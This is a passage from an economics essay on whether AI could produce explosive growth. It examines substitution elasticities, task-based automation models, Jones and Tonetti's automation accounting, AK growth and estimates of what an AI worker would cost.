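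σ across tasks is a different number from σ between capital and labour in total. In Jones and Tonetti's model, workers and machines are perfect substitutes within any single task, but the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, as cooking is for serving in a restaurant. When wages rise, firms slightly change how much of each task they use and also hand some borderline tasks to machines. The measured response of the capital-labour ratio includes both reactions, so the total σ is an upper bound on σ across tasks. Jones and Tonetti use this bound to defend a value of 0.3 across tasks, citing first Gechert and colleagues' estimate of 0.3 for capital and labour in total. The bound supports a low value, though Oberfield and Raval's range would also allow 0.5.

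How easily capital replaces labour also depends on the type of capital. In *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP*, Jerbashian (2026) separated European computing and communications equipment and intellectual property, which includes software, from all other capital, such as buildings and ordinary machinery. Jerbashian found that the first group was a gross substitute for labour and the second a gross complement. The estimated σ for all capital together was below 1 but rising.

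That makes it the most relevant result here for AI, but it needs some care. In the 2024 draft, Jerbashian used data for nine euro-area countries from 1996 to 2020. The σ for all capital together was above 1 when built up from separate kinds of capital, but below 1 when estimated in one step without separating them. Computing equipment and intellectual property together earned only about 6% of income in those countries in 2020, and labour's share had fallen only from 68% to 66%. The draft also cites work by Aum and Shin on South Korean firms, in which software replaces workers while computing equipment complements them. An AI system is software that runs on a great deal of computing equipment, so it is not obvious which finding a forecaster should apply.

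### Do past elasticities carry over to AI?

Taken at face value, a σ of 0.5 to 0.7 rules out growth driven by capital alone, since ten times the capital would not even double output. Jones and Tonetti add the example of computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as expected when an input that complements the others becomes plentiful. Oberfield and Raval consider the objection that expensive labour encourages people to invent substitutes for it. In their model, a σ that starts below 1 moves towards 1 as technology responds, but never passes it. However, the inventions in that model complement either capital or labour, unlike a machine that takes over a worker's job.

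The computer example is also less damaging than it looks. If an input's price halves while it keeps doing the same tasks, its share of income is multiplied by roughly 0.5^(1 − σ). Chip density has grown about 35% a year since 2000. If computing had become cheaper at that rate, a σ of 0.3 would have cut computers' share of income by more than 99%, but the share fell by only about 30%. This calculation is rough because a computer is more than its chips, but the gap is very large. Either σ was close to 1 for computers, or they took over new tasks fast enough to make up most of the difference.

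Trammell and Korinek build their case on the second possibility. They accept that σ is no higher than 1 today. Their point is that σ describes the machines that exist, and that AI could change it. They illustrate this with an economy in which people can use capital either as ordinary equipment or as robots:

Y = A × (zK)^α × (L + θ(1 − z)K)^(1−α)

Here A is overall technology, z is the fraction of capital that is equipment, and a unit of capital in the form of robots does the work of θ people. While robots are expensive nobody builds them, z is 1, and the formula is plain Cobb-Douglas with a σ of 1. Firms start to build robots once

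K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α)

With α at one third, robots become worth building when a robot that can replace one worker costs less than twice the value of the equipment each worker already uses. If each worker uses $100,000 of equipment, the threshold is $200,000 per robot. Once robots are being built, people and robots are perfect substitutes at the margin. An economist who had measured σ every year until then would have correctly found 1, with no warning that it was about to become infinite. Even if robots never improve, rising wages are enough to make them worth building eventually, provided they can be built at some finite cost.

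Trammell and Korinek's reasoning is sound. An elasticity measured while machines could do one set of tasks does not limit what happens when they can do another, just as land's importance to English output before 1760 was a poor guide to 1860. But their robot can do everything a worker does. If some tasks remain that only people can do, the low σ across tasks applies again. Nor has past automation consistently raised the measured σ. Oberfield and Raval's figure for American manufacturing fell from 0.60 in 1972 to 0.54 in 2007, while Jerbashian's European figure rose. A σ of about 0.5 to 0.7 is reasonable for a forecast in which AI continues the automation of recent decades, but not for one in which machines can do nearly all work, because that scenario assumes the change that would make the old estimate obsolete.

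Better evidence is possible, but the many randomised trials of AI do not supply it. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports productivity gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials, but such trials measure how much more a person gets done with AI, not how firms change their mix of AI and staff when relative costs change. The fall of 20% to 50% in demand for skills such as writing and translation on online freelance markets is closer to the evidence needed, but it concerns single tasks, where almost everyone already agrees that substitution can be easy.

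A direct estimate of σ between AI and labour could copy Oberfield and Raval's design by comparing similar firms in places where wages differ for reasons unrelated to technology. σ is above 1 if firms in the higher-wage places spend more on AI relative to their wage bill, and below 1 if they spend relatively less.

AI's share of income over time is a cruder guide to σ. Halving AI's price should cut that share by about 30% if σ is 0.5 and double it if σ is 2. But the share of any new technology rises while firms are still adopting it. Computers' share rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s before it fell, so a few years of booming AI revenue would be weak evidence about σ. A share that kept rising for a decade after adoption had levelled off, while AI went on getting cheaper, would be hard to reconcile with a σ below 1. A rising share for capital as a whole, one of the economist William Nordhaus's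 tests for an approaching growth explosion, would also be evidence against a σ below 1, but its cause would be just as hard to identify.

None of these measurements would let a forecaster predict a threshold like the one in Trammell and Korinek's model. That requires knowing how many of the economy's tasks machines can do, and what a machine costs compared with the person it would replace.

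## When some tasks are automated: finding which factor limits output

Trammell and Korinek's robot can do everything a worker does, but real machines do only part of the work. Economists who study automation therefore usually divide production into tasks. Whether labour or capital limits output then depends on how many of the tasks machines can do and how many machines there are to do them.

### Output as a list of tasks

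Joseph Zeira proposed the basic model in 1998, and Aghion, Jones and Jones explain it in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. People do each task until somebody automates it, after which a machine can do it. Zeira combined the tasks in Cobb-Douglas form, with capital's exponent α equal to the importance of the tasks that machines do. If technology improves at a rate g, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1 − α), because higher output pays for more machines, which raise output again. With g at 1.33% a year, growth is 2% when α is 1/3, 2.7% when it is 1/2 and 6.7% when it is 4/5.

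If that were right, two centuries of automation should have raised both growth and capital's share of income, yet both stayed fairly steady for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested that people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones, so the automated fraction of tasks need not rise. Aghion and colleagues instead assumed a fixed list of tasks that are gross complements.

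In their model machines can do a share b of the tasks. Firms spread their machines evenly over those tasks and their workers evenly over the others, which puts K/b machines on each automated task and L/(1 − b) workers on each human one. With σ now standing for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ as before:

Y = [b × (K/b)^ρ + (1 − b) × (L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula shrinks to

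Y = 1 / (b²/K + (1 − b)²/L)

A unit of capital here means enough equipment to do one worker's work on any task it can do, so K = 10 and L = 1 describe an economy with ten such machines per worker. If machines can do half the tasks, output is 1/(0.025 + 0.25), or about 3.6. The 0.25 comes from the human tasks and is ten times the 0.025 from the machine tasks, so a shortage of labour accounts for nearly all of the limit on output.

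### The switch point

Suppose machines become able to do one more task. Handing it over spreads the machines a little more thinly and concentrates the workers on what remains. Aghion and colleagues note that this raises output only if each automated task already gets more machines than each human task gets workers:

K/b > L/(1 − b), which rearranges to b < K/(K + L)

The right-hand side is the switch point. With ten machines and one worker, it is 10/11, or about 91%. At that point every task gets 11 units of work, so output is 11. If machines could do 95% of tasks, firms would gain nothing by using them on the extra 4%. If machines could do every task and firms replaced all their workers, output would fall to 10. Past the switch point, the ability to automate more tasks adds nothing to output until the economy builds more machines. Ten more machines would move the switch point to about 95%,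 where output would be 21.

| Share of tasks machines can do (b) | Output | Wage | Capital share | Output with unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 35% | 11 |
| 0.75 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 47% | 16 |
| 0.9 | 11.0 | 1.2 | 89% | 100 |
| 10/11 and above | 11 | 1 | 91% | 121 or more |

The last column is 1/(1 − b)², the most output one worker could ever support. When half of tasks are automated, the economy already produces 3.6 out of a possible 4, so a thousand more machines would add almost nothing. At 90%, it produces 11 out of a possible 100, so more machines are worth building. The same investment boom would therefore raise growth much more in the second economy.

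The shift from labour to capital is gradual. Capital's share of income overtakes labour's at b = 0.76, but an extra worker adds more output than an extra machine until b reaches 0.91. From there on, the two add the same amount, and σ no longer matters because every task gets the same amount of work and output is K + L.

### The race between automation and capital

The formula is equivalent to the ordinary CES function with A = 1/b² multiplying capital and B = 1/(1 − b)² multiplying labour. As b rises, B rises and A falls. At b = 0.5, for example, one worker counts for four. Aghion and colleagues therefore call automation labour-augmenting and capital-depleting, which is the reverse of what most people would guess. The capital-depleting effect also makes machines seem to get worse in Young's figures. If tasks were gross substitutes, both effects would reverse.

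Uzawa's condition for steady growth was technology that multiplies labour, and automation meets it. If σ is 0.5 and machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year, B grows by 2% a year indefinitely, with no other technical progress. Aghion and colleagues simulated such an economy, starting with no automation. Growth stays steady and capital's share levels off at about a third, even though people end up doing almost none of the tasks. They still receive two thirds of income because the few tasks they do are essential and everything else has become cheap. The economist William Baumol described this "cost disease" in 1967, observing that fast-improving sectors such as farming shrink as a share of the economy while slower ones expand. A century of 2% growth is therefore poor evidence that machines are far from doing everything.

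Wages also rise with automation, but only up to a point. In the table, the wage climbs from 1 to 4.7 and then falls back to 1, its level with no machines, even though output ends up 11 times higher. Past the peak, there are too few machines for the automated tasks to keep up with the remaining tasks, which have more and more workers. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled this in 2024 as a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation is slow enough, investment keeps up and wages may rise indefinitely, but if automation outpaces investment, wages can fall well before machines can do every task.

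With σ at 0.5, the wage peaks when the share of tasks left to people falls to the square root of L/(K + L). That share is 30% with ten machines per worker and 10% with 99. So automation can rise from 70% to 90% of tasks without passing the peak if the number of machines per worker also rises from ten to 99. The wage would then be about 30, compared with 1.2 without the extra machines.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove a more general version. In a competitive economy with constant returns, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per worker. When the actual share is above that level, which they think is the more likely case, automation raises wages while cutting labour's share. Jones gives radiologists as an example of the stage where automation raises wages. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals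 should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Jones expects pay to fall in jobs where AI does every task, and gives Uber drivers as an example.

### Measuring automation since 1950

A forecaster needs b to use any of this, but no statistical office publishes it. Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure it for the United States in *Past Automation and Future AI*. The newest version is National Bureau of Economic Research Working Paper 36050, dated 23 November 2026. The numbers have changed between drafts, and the full accounting below uses those from version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026.

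In their model a firm gives each task to whichever is cheaper, a machine or a worker. Machines improve until the two costs meet, and then the task changes hands. On that day nothing is gained, precisely because the costs are equal. The gain comes afterwards, when the task improves at the speed of machines instead of the speed of people. For the economy as a whole:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × gap

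The gap is how much faster machines improve at a given task than people do. The baseline is people's improvement plus any progress unrelated to automation. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 35%. These figures give one equation with two unknowns, the gap and the baseline.

Jones and Tonetti separate the two using B, the technology that multiplies labour. B grew by 2.3% a year, partly because workers concentrated on fewer tasks. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, this concentration adds x/(1 − σ) to the growth of B. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, it adds 2.4 percentage points, slightly more than B's total growth. The baseline is then about −0.1% a year, and the gap is 3.6 points.

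That is a lower limit on the gap, provided the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks left to people. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess or large calculations, tend to be easy for machines. If firms mostly automated tasks that took little labour to begin with, the true gap could be smaller.

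Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of x "heroic". They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but instead asked Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to list at least 100 essential tasks per sector. Each task had to be one that people could in principle do and that firms did both in 1950 and today. The tool then estimated, at ten-year intervals, what percentage of each task was automated, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the estimates. For private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

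| Sector and period | TFP growth a year | Human tasks automated a year | Gap (points a year) | TFP growth lost if automation had stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950–2023 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers, 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade, 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
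| Software, 1987–2017 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

The last column shows what would have happened if machines had improved as fast as they did, but firms could use them only on the tasks already automated in the first year. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of private business income, which was 42% in 2023, would have fallen to practically nothing. Machines would have been improving at a less and less important part of the economy, and 1.0 of the 1.2 percentage points of annual TFP growth would have disappeared. The loss is larger for private business than for the industries within it mainly because the private business calculation rules out new automation from 1950, while the industry calculations do so from 1987.

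The share of growth that came from automation therefore depends on what one counts. At the moment a task switches to machines, the share is zero. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts it at around half. It is 87% if one counts all the growth machines went on to produce in the tasks they took over after 1950.

The 87% is sensitive to σ, falling to 57% at σ = 0.1 and exceeding 100% at σ = 0.5. The automation rate matters even more. If the true rate was half the chatbot's estimate, the gap for private business shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the finding that machines improve much faster than people disappears. An AI system's guess at how automated American business was in 1957 could easily be off by that much. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti described the chatbot estimates as the weak point in the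 results.

In 2024, Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the Aghion chapter, and Xiaojie Liu got a different result for manufacturing. They assumed that productivity grew only through automation and better machines, and estimated both from industry data. They found that machines had improved little within automated tasks since 1960. They also showed that growth can be steady even when automation is far from complete, because automation raises capital's share of income while better machines lower it.

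The disagreement is probably about timing. Jones and Tonetti assume that a task is automated exactly when a machine can do it for the same cost as a worker, so all the gain comes from later improvement. But if the machine is already much cheaper when it first becomes able to do the task, as in Aghion and colleagues' model, the switch itself raises output. With Jones and Tonetti's own automation rate, and 60% of tasks automated on average over the period, these jumps would have added about one percentage point a year to TFP growth, even without rapid improvement afterwards. Either way, automation accounts for most of the growth. The jump seems the more natural assumption for AI, since software that can translate contracts costs a tiny fraction of a translator's fee from the first day.

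### How far away the switch point is

In 2023, machines did 81% of tasks in the American economy and capital received 42% of income. In Aghion and colleagues' model, an economy with those figures has its switch point at 87% if σ is 0.2, 90% if σ is 0.3 and 96% if σ is 0.5. All three are above 81%, so by this rough estimate labour is still the binding factor, though by a smaller margin than one might expect.

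If AI became able to do every remaining task tomorrow and nobody built a single new machine, output in this model would rise by 10%, 19% or 62% respectively, then stop rising until the capital stock grew, which the next section covers. While capital is fixed, more automation raises the wage only if capital's share is below σ × b, which at today's figures requires a σ above 0.52. Autor and Kausik's optimism is therefore right only if σ is above 0.52, and published estimates lie on both sides of that value.

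I would not lean on the decimals.

The model treats machines as equally good at everything they can do, and the 81% figure comes from the chatbot. The useful part is the order of magnitude, a one-off gain of tens of percent from automation alone, without a great deal of new capital.

### What one weak link is worth

Jones and Tonetti also work out the gain from making part of the economy infinitely productive. If the tasks in question account for a share s of GDP and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

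(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Cognitive work that can be done remotely accounts for roughly a third of GDP. If AI did all of it without limit, output would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3, by half at σ = 0.5 and by 238% at σ = 0.75. Conversable Economist reports a 19% gain from a similar exercise in Jones's journal article, in which AI replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2, but at σ = 0.5 the same change would double output.

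The assumption that nothing else changes leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48%. That is more than twice the published figure, though still far from an explosion in output. New capital would increase the gain further.

A productivity loss in a weak-link task can reduce output far more than a gain of the same size raises it. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quotes two figures from the paper. A tenfold productivity gain in tasks worth 1% of GDP raises output by less than 1%, while a tenfold loss in the same tasks immediately cuts output by 68%. Neely's example is an outage of the system that the airline Delta uses to calculate each aircraft's weight and balance, which delayed more than 1,000 flights.

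The CES formula reproduces the 68% loss if σ is 0.2, but gives a loss of 39% if σ is 0.3 and only 8% if σ is 0.5. A σ of 0.2 looks low for a forecast that runs for decades. It may well describe the first day of a power cut, but over several years firms find ways round a failed supplier, and the plants that Oberfield and Raval studied substituted more once they had time to adjust.

### Two simulated futures

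For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti let automation lead to further automation. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They ran the model forward with two sets of numbers, again in version 0.4.

If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant 2% growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, with a gap of 9.5 points, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. That path starts at 4.2% a year, twice the long-run US average, so a forecaster should count the forty years to infinite income from whenever such growth begins, not from 2020.

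Whether machines eventually do the last few tasks hardly affects the slow simulation for 75 years, but it determines growth after that. If machines end up doing every task, growth explodes. If people keep doing 3% of tasks forever, growth ends up at 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. They chose that rate by "introspection", to fit the low baseline in the data.

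They also derive a number, Φ, that measures how strongly the loop feeds itself:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + x/(1 − σ)) / growth of output

When Φ is above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. The slow case assumes that people improve at 0.5%, x is 1.7% and output grows at 3%, which makes Φ almost exactly 1. The full calibration gives 0.95, with growth rising over centuries towards 19% a year. The computer case gives about 2. In the slow case, a σ of 0.5 would raise Φ to 1.3, and halving the automation rate would lower it to 0.6. The business-as-usual forecast is therefore close to the border between two quite different long-run outcomes, and the inputs aren't accurate enough to show which side it is on.

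The revisions have also been large. In January, the gap was at least 5 points, the freeze eliminated essentially all TFP growth, and income in 2060 was 19% above trend. By the summer, σ had dropped to 0.2 and the fast simulation reached 13% growth by 2040, according to the blog Bayesian Investor, while growth on the slow path remained slow throughout the revisions.

### Will AI follow the old pattern?

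*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) accepts the history but doubts the forecast. It objects that in the model one stock of ideas improves every task at once, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where returns are highest. Firms do have that incentive, but they also had it in 1950, and the measured automation rate already reflects it, so the objection matters only if AI makes it easier to aim research at bottlenecks.

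Coey also proposes adding digital workers as a third input that investment can multiply. Jones and Tonetti's model can already represent them, because a new way of doing a task with machines is equivalent to higher machine productivity on that task. Adding digital workers changes the forecast only if they are good at tasks that machines now do badly, so the dispute is about what digital workers can do. Coey's strongest point is that data from the last forty years or more may be a poor guide to parameters that AI has begun to change in the last three to five years. Two more of Coey's suggestions, that AI could improve itself and that it could make ideas easier to find, concern automated research.

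Jones and Tonetti list work that people will probably still do for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor instead expects general-purpose robots to let AI outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once people no longer do the weak-link tasks. This is true in the task model, where output beyond the switch point is K + L whatever σ is. The forecast therefore depends on the robots arriving on time. The evidence for that is mostly AI's progress on cognitive tests, plus some early results on robot dexterity, and the inference from cognitive progress to capable robots is the weakest part of the argument.

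Bayesian Investor adds that people could keep doing jobs like dementia care without slowing industrial expansion. This challenges the assumption that every task is essential. It may be correct for steel or data centres, but it is less convincing for GDP. As manufactured goods get cheaper, people spend a larger share of their income on whatever is still scarce, so GDP growth comes to depend on the supply of those goods and services.

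In slides from May 2026, Jones responds to forecasts of sudden change with the example of the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than twenty years after the American military's 2005 race for driverless vehicles. According to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of the journal article, Jones has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 as a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic, which contacted Jones after the article was finished.

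Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are closer to Jones. They believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. Their baseline is about double the rate in Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation and well below the rate in the fast one. In the task model, their forecast implies that b will rise quickly but a few human tasks, or a shortage of machines, will keep limiting output.

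## Growth when machines can do all the work

Once machines can do the last few human tasks, only a shortage of machines can hold output back, and an economy can cure that by building more of them. Past the switch point output is K + L, with each machine counted as one worker. The number of people hardly changes while the machines multiply, so before long output is simply proportional to capital:

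Y = A × K

Here A is the output that a unit of capital yields in a year. Economists call this the AK model.

### How fast machines reproduce

Capital still grows by saving minus wear, sY − δK. With Y equal to AK, that gives

growth rate = sA − δ

Neither labour nor technical progress appears in the formula, and because output keeps pace with capital, growth never fades.

Growth need not be fast, though. Capital in rich countries is worth about three years of output, which puts A, the output per unit of capital, at about a third. If machines took over all the work at that ratio, with saving at 22% of output and depreciation at 5% of capital a year, the economy would grow by 2.3% a year, slower than the world economy grows now. It would grow by 17% a year with A at 1, and by 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, with A at 1.6.

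Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. At A = 1/3, a machine takes three years to produce its own value. Since people consume 78% of what it makes, building a copy from the rest takes nearly fourteen years. At A = 1.6, it takes less than three years.

If A rises, growth accelerates. If A improves by 2% a year, an economy that starts at A = 1 passes 30% growth after 23 years, and one that starts at A = 1/3 does so after 79 years. Trammell and Korinek expect inventors to raise A, because once labour is no longer scarce, the profitable inventions are those that make machines more productive. That would end the pattern Uzawa described, in which technology multiplies only labour. When A rises at a steady rate, the growth rate in this formula rises exponentially but stays finite at every date.

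The saving rate could change too. The return on capital is A, so at A = 1 it is about 100% a year before depreciation. People might save more because the return is so high, or save less because they feel richer. Income would also shift from wage earners to owners of capital, who save a larger share of it. Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about how people spread consumption over time, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

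### What an AI worker costs

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 how cheap artificial labour would have to be for explosive growth. With American figures for capital and the workforce, and with wear ignored, growth in their model exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of one AI worker. They put c at about $15,000, which requires a saving rate of at least 20%. Western countries have often saved that much, and several East Asian ones far more.

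The $15,000 is the number of operations a human brain does in a year divided by the number a dollar buys. Joseph Carlsmith's best guess in 2020 was that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu priced the H100, then Nvidia's flagship data-centre chip, at $30,000 and added another $30,000 for energy. They assumed that the chip runs for three years at 40% of its peak of 4 × 10^15 operations a second. This works out to roughly 2 × 10^18 operations per dollar.

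But this is the cost of a brain's worth of computing for one year. The model's input should be the cost of buying the machine, which keeps working in later years. On the same inputs, a brain's worth of computing takes five eighths of an H100, which costs $37,500 with the energy allowance. Explosive growth then requires a saving rate of 38%.

Hardware has since improved. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips in late 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations a second, 2.5 times as much as in early 2023. An 8-bit operation counts as eight bit-operations, so enough chips to match a brain while running at 40% of peak would cost about $14,000. Adding the same amount for energy, as Erdil and Besiroglu did, gives about $29,000. In Epoch's data, the H100's peak is about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. The 2023 calculation assumed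 twice that, which the chip can reach only in calculations where it can skip zeros.

Their condition implies that A = 0.3 × (150,000/c)^0.7. The growth rates below assume 22% saving and 5% wear.

| Cost of one AI worker | Basis | A | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Late-2025 cost cut to about a sixth | 3.2 | 66% |
| $15,000 | Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 figure | 1.5 | 28% |
| $29,000 | Late-2025 chips | 0.96 | 16% |
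| $129,000 | Late-2025 chips plus a $100,000 robot | 0.33 | 2% |
| $290,000 | Late-2025 chips, if a brain does 10^16 operations a second | 0.19 | None, because wear exceeds investment |

Erdil and Besiroglu left robots out of the cost of an AI worker, though they mention that industrial systems for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, growth would be back at 2%. Many jobs don't need a robot, so the true average cost lies somewhere between the rows.

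The estimate of the brain's computing speed matters just as much. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that at 10^16 operations a second, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. Other published estimates run as high as 10^18. Each tenfold increase in the estimate would take a little under six years of chip progress to offset if performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year, the average rate Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025.

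Some corrections lower the cost. A machine that runs day and night works nearly five times the hours of a full-time employee, which would offset half or more of a tenfold error in the brain figure. Brain operations may also be the wrong unit. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) compares two methods. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a brain gives about 100,000 workers. Counting tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, and comparing them with what a person gets through in a working day gives 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The token method also implies that an hour of programming, for which a person is paid $50 to $100, costs $1 to $10 with the model GPT-5. These figures cover only tasks that AI can already do, but they suggest that the brain method overstates the cost of thinking.

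Erdil and Besiroglu do not strongly endorse their own calculation. They found that delays of a few years between investing and getting the machines barely change the result, but they take another objection more seriously. If people are the only consumers, doubling the workforce with machines requires each person to consume twice as much, which may be harder to achieve than feeding and housing twice as many people. They reply that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output enormously without any new technology. However, more labour alone would not achieve this if some of what rich people buy is naturally scarce, such as houses by the sea.

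### Cheaper machines, dearer workers, more data

The obvious way to reach full automation is for machines to become cheap. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks falls by a factor of five to ten a year for frontier models. A September 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the fall at 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

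Suppose the first AI able to do any desk job costs $1 million per worker. With the saving and depreciation rates assumed in the table, growth passes 30% once that cost falls to about $14,000. This would take less than two years if the cost fell 13-fold a year, and less than three if it fell fivefold a year. If only the chips improved, it would take almost eleven years.

Those price falls apply to abilities that AI already has. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has come from costlier models. The price falls also don't apply to robot bodies. Denain and Rivière stress in *How fast could robot production scale up?* that factories have to build each robot from physical components, so production would lag behind even a sudden jump in what robots can do.

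Rising wages can also make machines worthwhile. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which wages rise and computers get cheaper until a machine that can replace a person costs no more than the person. If computer prices halve every two years, growth in the model jumps from 4.3% a year to 45%, and output doubles every 18 months. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubles every 1.7 years, which is close to Hanson's assumption.

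Nearly all of the jump comes from falling computer prices. Hanson assumed diminishing returns to all inputs together, so the model is not AK. If computers stopped getting cheaper, the same formula would give 4.3% growth even with machines doing all the work. If some jobs remained exclusively human and labour's exponent fell from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero, output would double every 27 months. In a variant where technology improves with experience, lowering that exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, which makes the variant too sensitive to be much use for forecasting. Hanson also cited an extrapolation of past growth, with wide uncertainty, in which output would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, but that date has passed without any such change.

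In Trammell and Korinek's model, robots become profitable once each costs less than twice the value of the equipment each worker uses. This can happen even if robot prices never fall, as long as equipment per worker keeps growing. If that equipment is worth $100,000 and grows by 2% a year, a $1 million robot becomes profitable after 81 years. If the robot's price also falls by 5% a year, it takes 23 years.

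Growth would rise slowly after robots first become profitable to use. At that point a robot earns the same return as ordinary equipment, about 11% a year when capital's share of income is a third and capital is worth three years of output. With a saving rate of 22%, investment out of that return alone would not cover depreciation. The return rises only as general technology improves. If productivity rises by 1.33% a year, the rate behind 2% growth in Solow's model, and robots themselves never improve, growth would still be around 3% fifty years after the first robot and would take about two centuries to reach 30%. Rising wages alone can therefore make robots profitable, but explosive growth within a forecaster's horizon needs better or cheaper machines.

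Data could supply the improvement. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) modelled an economy where doing a task produces data that make machines better at it. Firms therefore get more from machines on tasks they have already automated, and machines can also take over new ones. As with other inputs, each extra batch of data helps less than the last, but data never wear out.

If the stock of capital is fixed, automation is slow. The share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time. If it fell in inverse proportion to time, for example, people would do 20% of tasks after ten years, 10% after twenty and 5% after forty. Machines could do these remaining tasks, but the limited computing power is worth more on other tasks. When some tasks share data, automation of the others can also be delayed. If software firms' data mostly improve software, that sector keeps drawing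 in capital, and automation reaches the rest of the economy later.

Once firms can also invest, output becomes infinite at a finite date. More capital raises output, which generates more data. The data raise A, and a higher A leads to more investment. If A rises as output to the power ω, this is the hyperbolic law with an exponent of 1 + ω. Output in an economy initially growing at 17% would become infinite in about 59 years if ω were 0.1 and in about 20 if it were 0.3. Farboodi and colleagues prove that such a date exists even when tasks are strong complements, whereas most models of capital-driven growth require σ above 1. Their result depends on data raising machine productivity without limit. With a ceiling, A would stop rising and growth would settle at sA − δ.

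### When computers set the wage

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) drops the assumption that all tasks are alike and distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, running logistics and advancing science, must expand for output to keep growing. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows without limit. Restrepo suggests this may include crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economists' work.

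The model assumes that enough computing power (compute) can replicate any kind of work, and that compute grows without bound. Computers then end up doing all the bottleneck work. If only people did one essential task, the amount of it done would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and using computers for that task would become more and more valuable until someone did so. People may always do some supplementary work, because automating it never becomes worth the compute.

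In the case where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + q × L)

where Q is the economy's compute, q is the compute needed to replace one worker, and A is now the output from a unit of compute. Output is linear in compute and grows at the same rate. Each worker's wage is A × q, the value of the compute that the worker saves. People in supplementary jobs earn less than that, since otherwise computers would take those jobs too. Because wages have this ceiling while output has none, labour's share of income tends to zero.

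That could take years. Labour's share is qL/(Q + qL), which is a half when computers can do as much work as people. An October 2026 estimate listed by Epoch AI suggests that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. The frontier figure is about one agent for every 20 to 100 of the world's 3.5 billion workers. Computing capacity on Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, according to Trammell and Korinek. At that pace, the frontier agents would match the human workforce four to six years after 2027, if each could do a person's whole job.

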